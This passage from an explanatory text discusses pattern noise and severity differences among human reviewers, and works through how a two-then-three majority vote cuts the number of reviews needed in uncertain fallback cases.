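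Large projects can therefore remove differences in reviewers' severity with little effort, but they mostly can't remove pattern noise as easily. A calibration session can settle the particular disputes that reviewers bring to it. Only averaging reduces pattern noise regardless of its cause, and it multiplies the work.

Severity correction can do little in human fallback, because a reviewer often gives only a pass or a fail. But averaging takes fewer reviews there than the table suggests. A company that wants the majority verdict of three reviewers can ask two first and call the third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. In the earlier example, where reviewers erred independently on 30% of 150 uncertain cases, the first two would disagree on 42% of them. The company would need about 363 reviews instead of 450 to reach the same verdicts. That is about 18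 reviews for each error saved, compared with 20 when a single reviewer handles each case. The saving depends on the second reviewer not seeing the first one's verdict.
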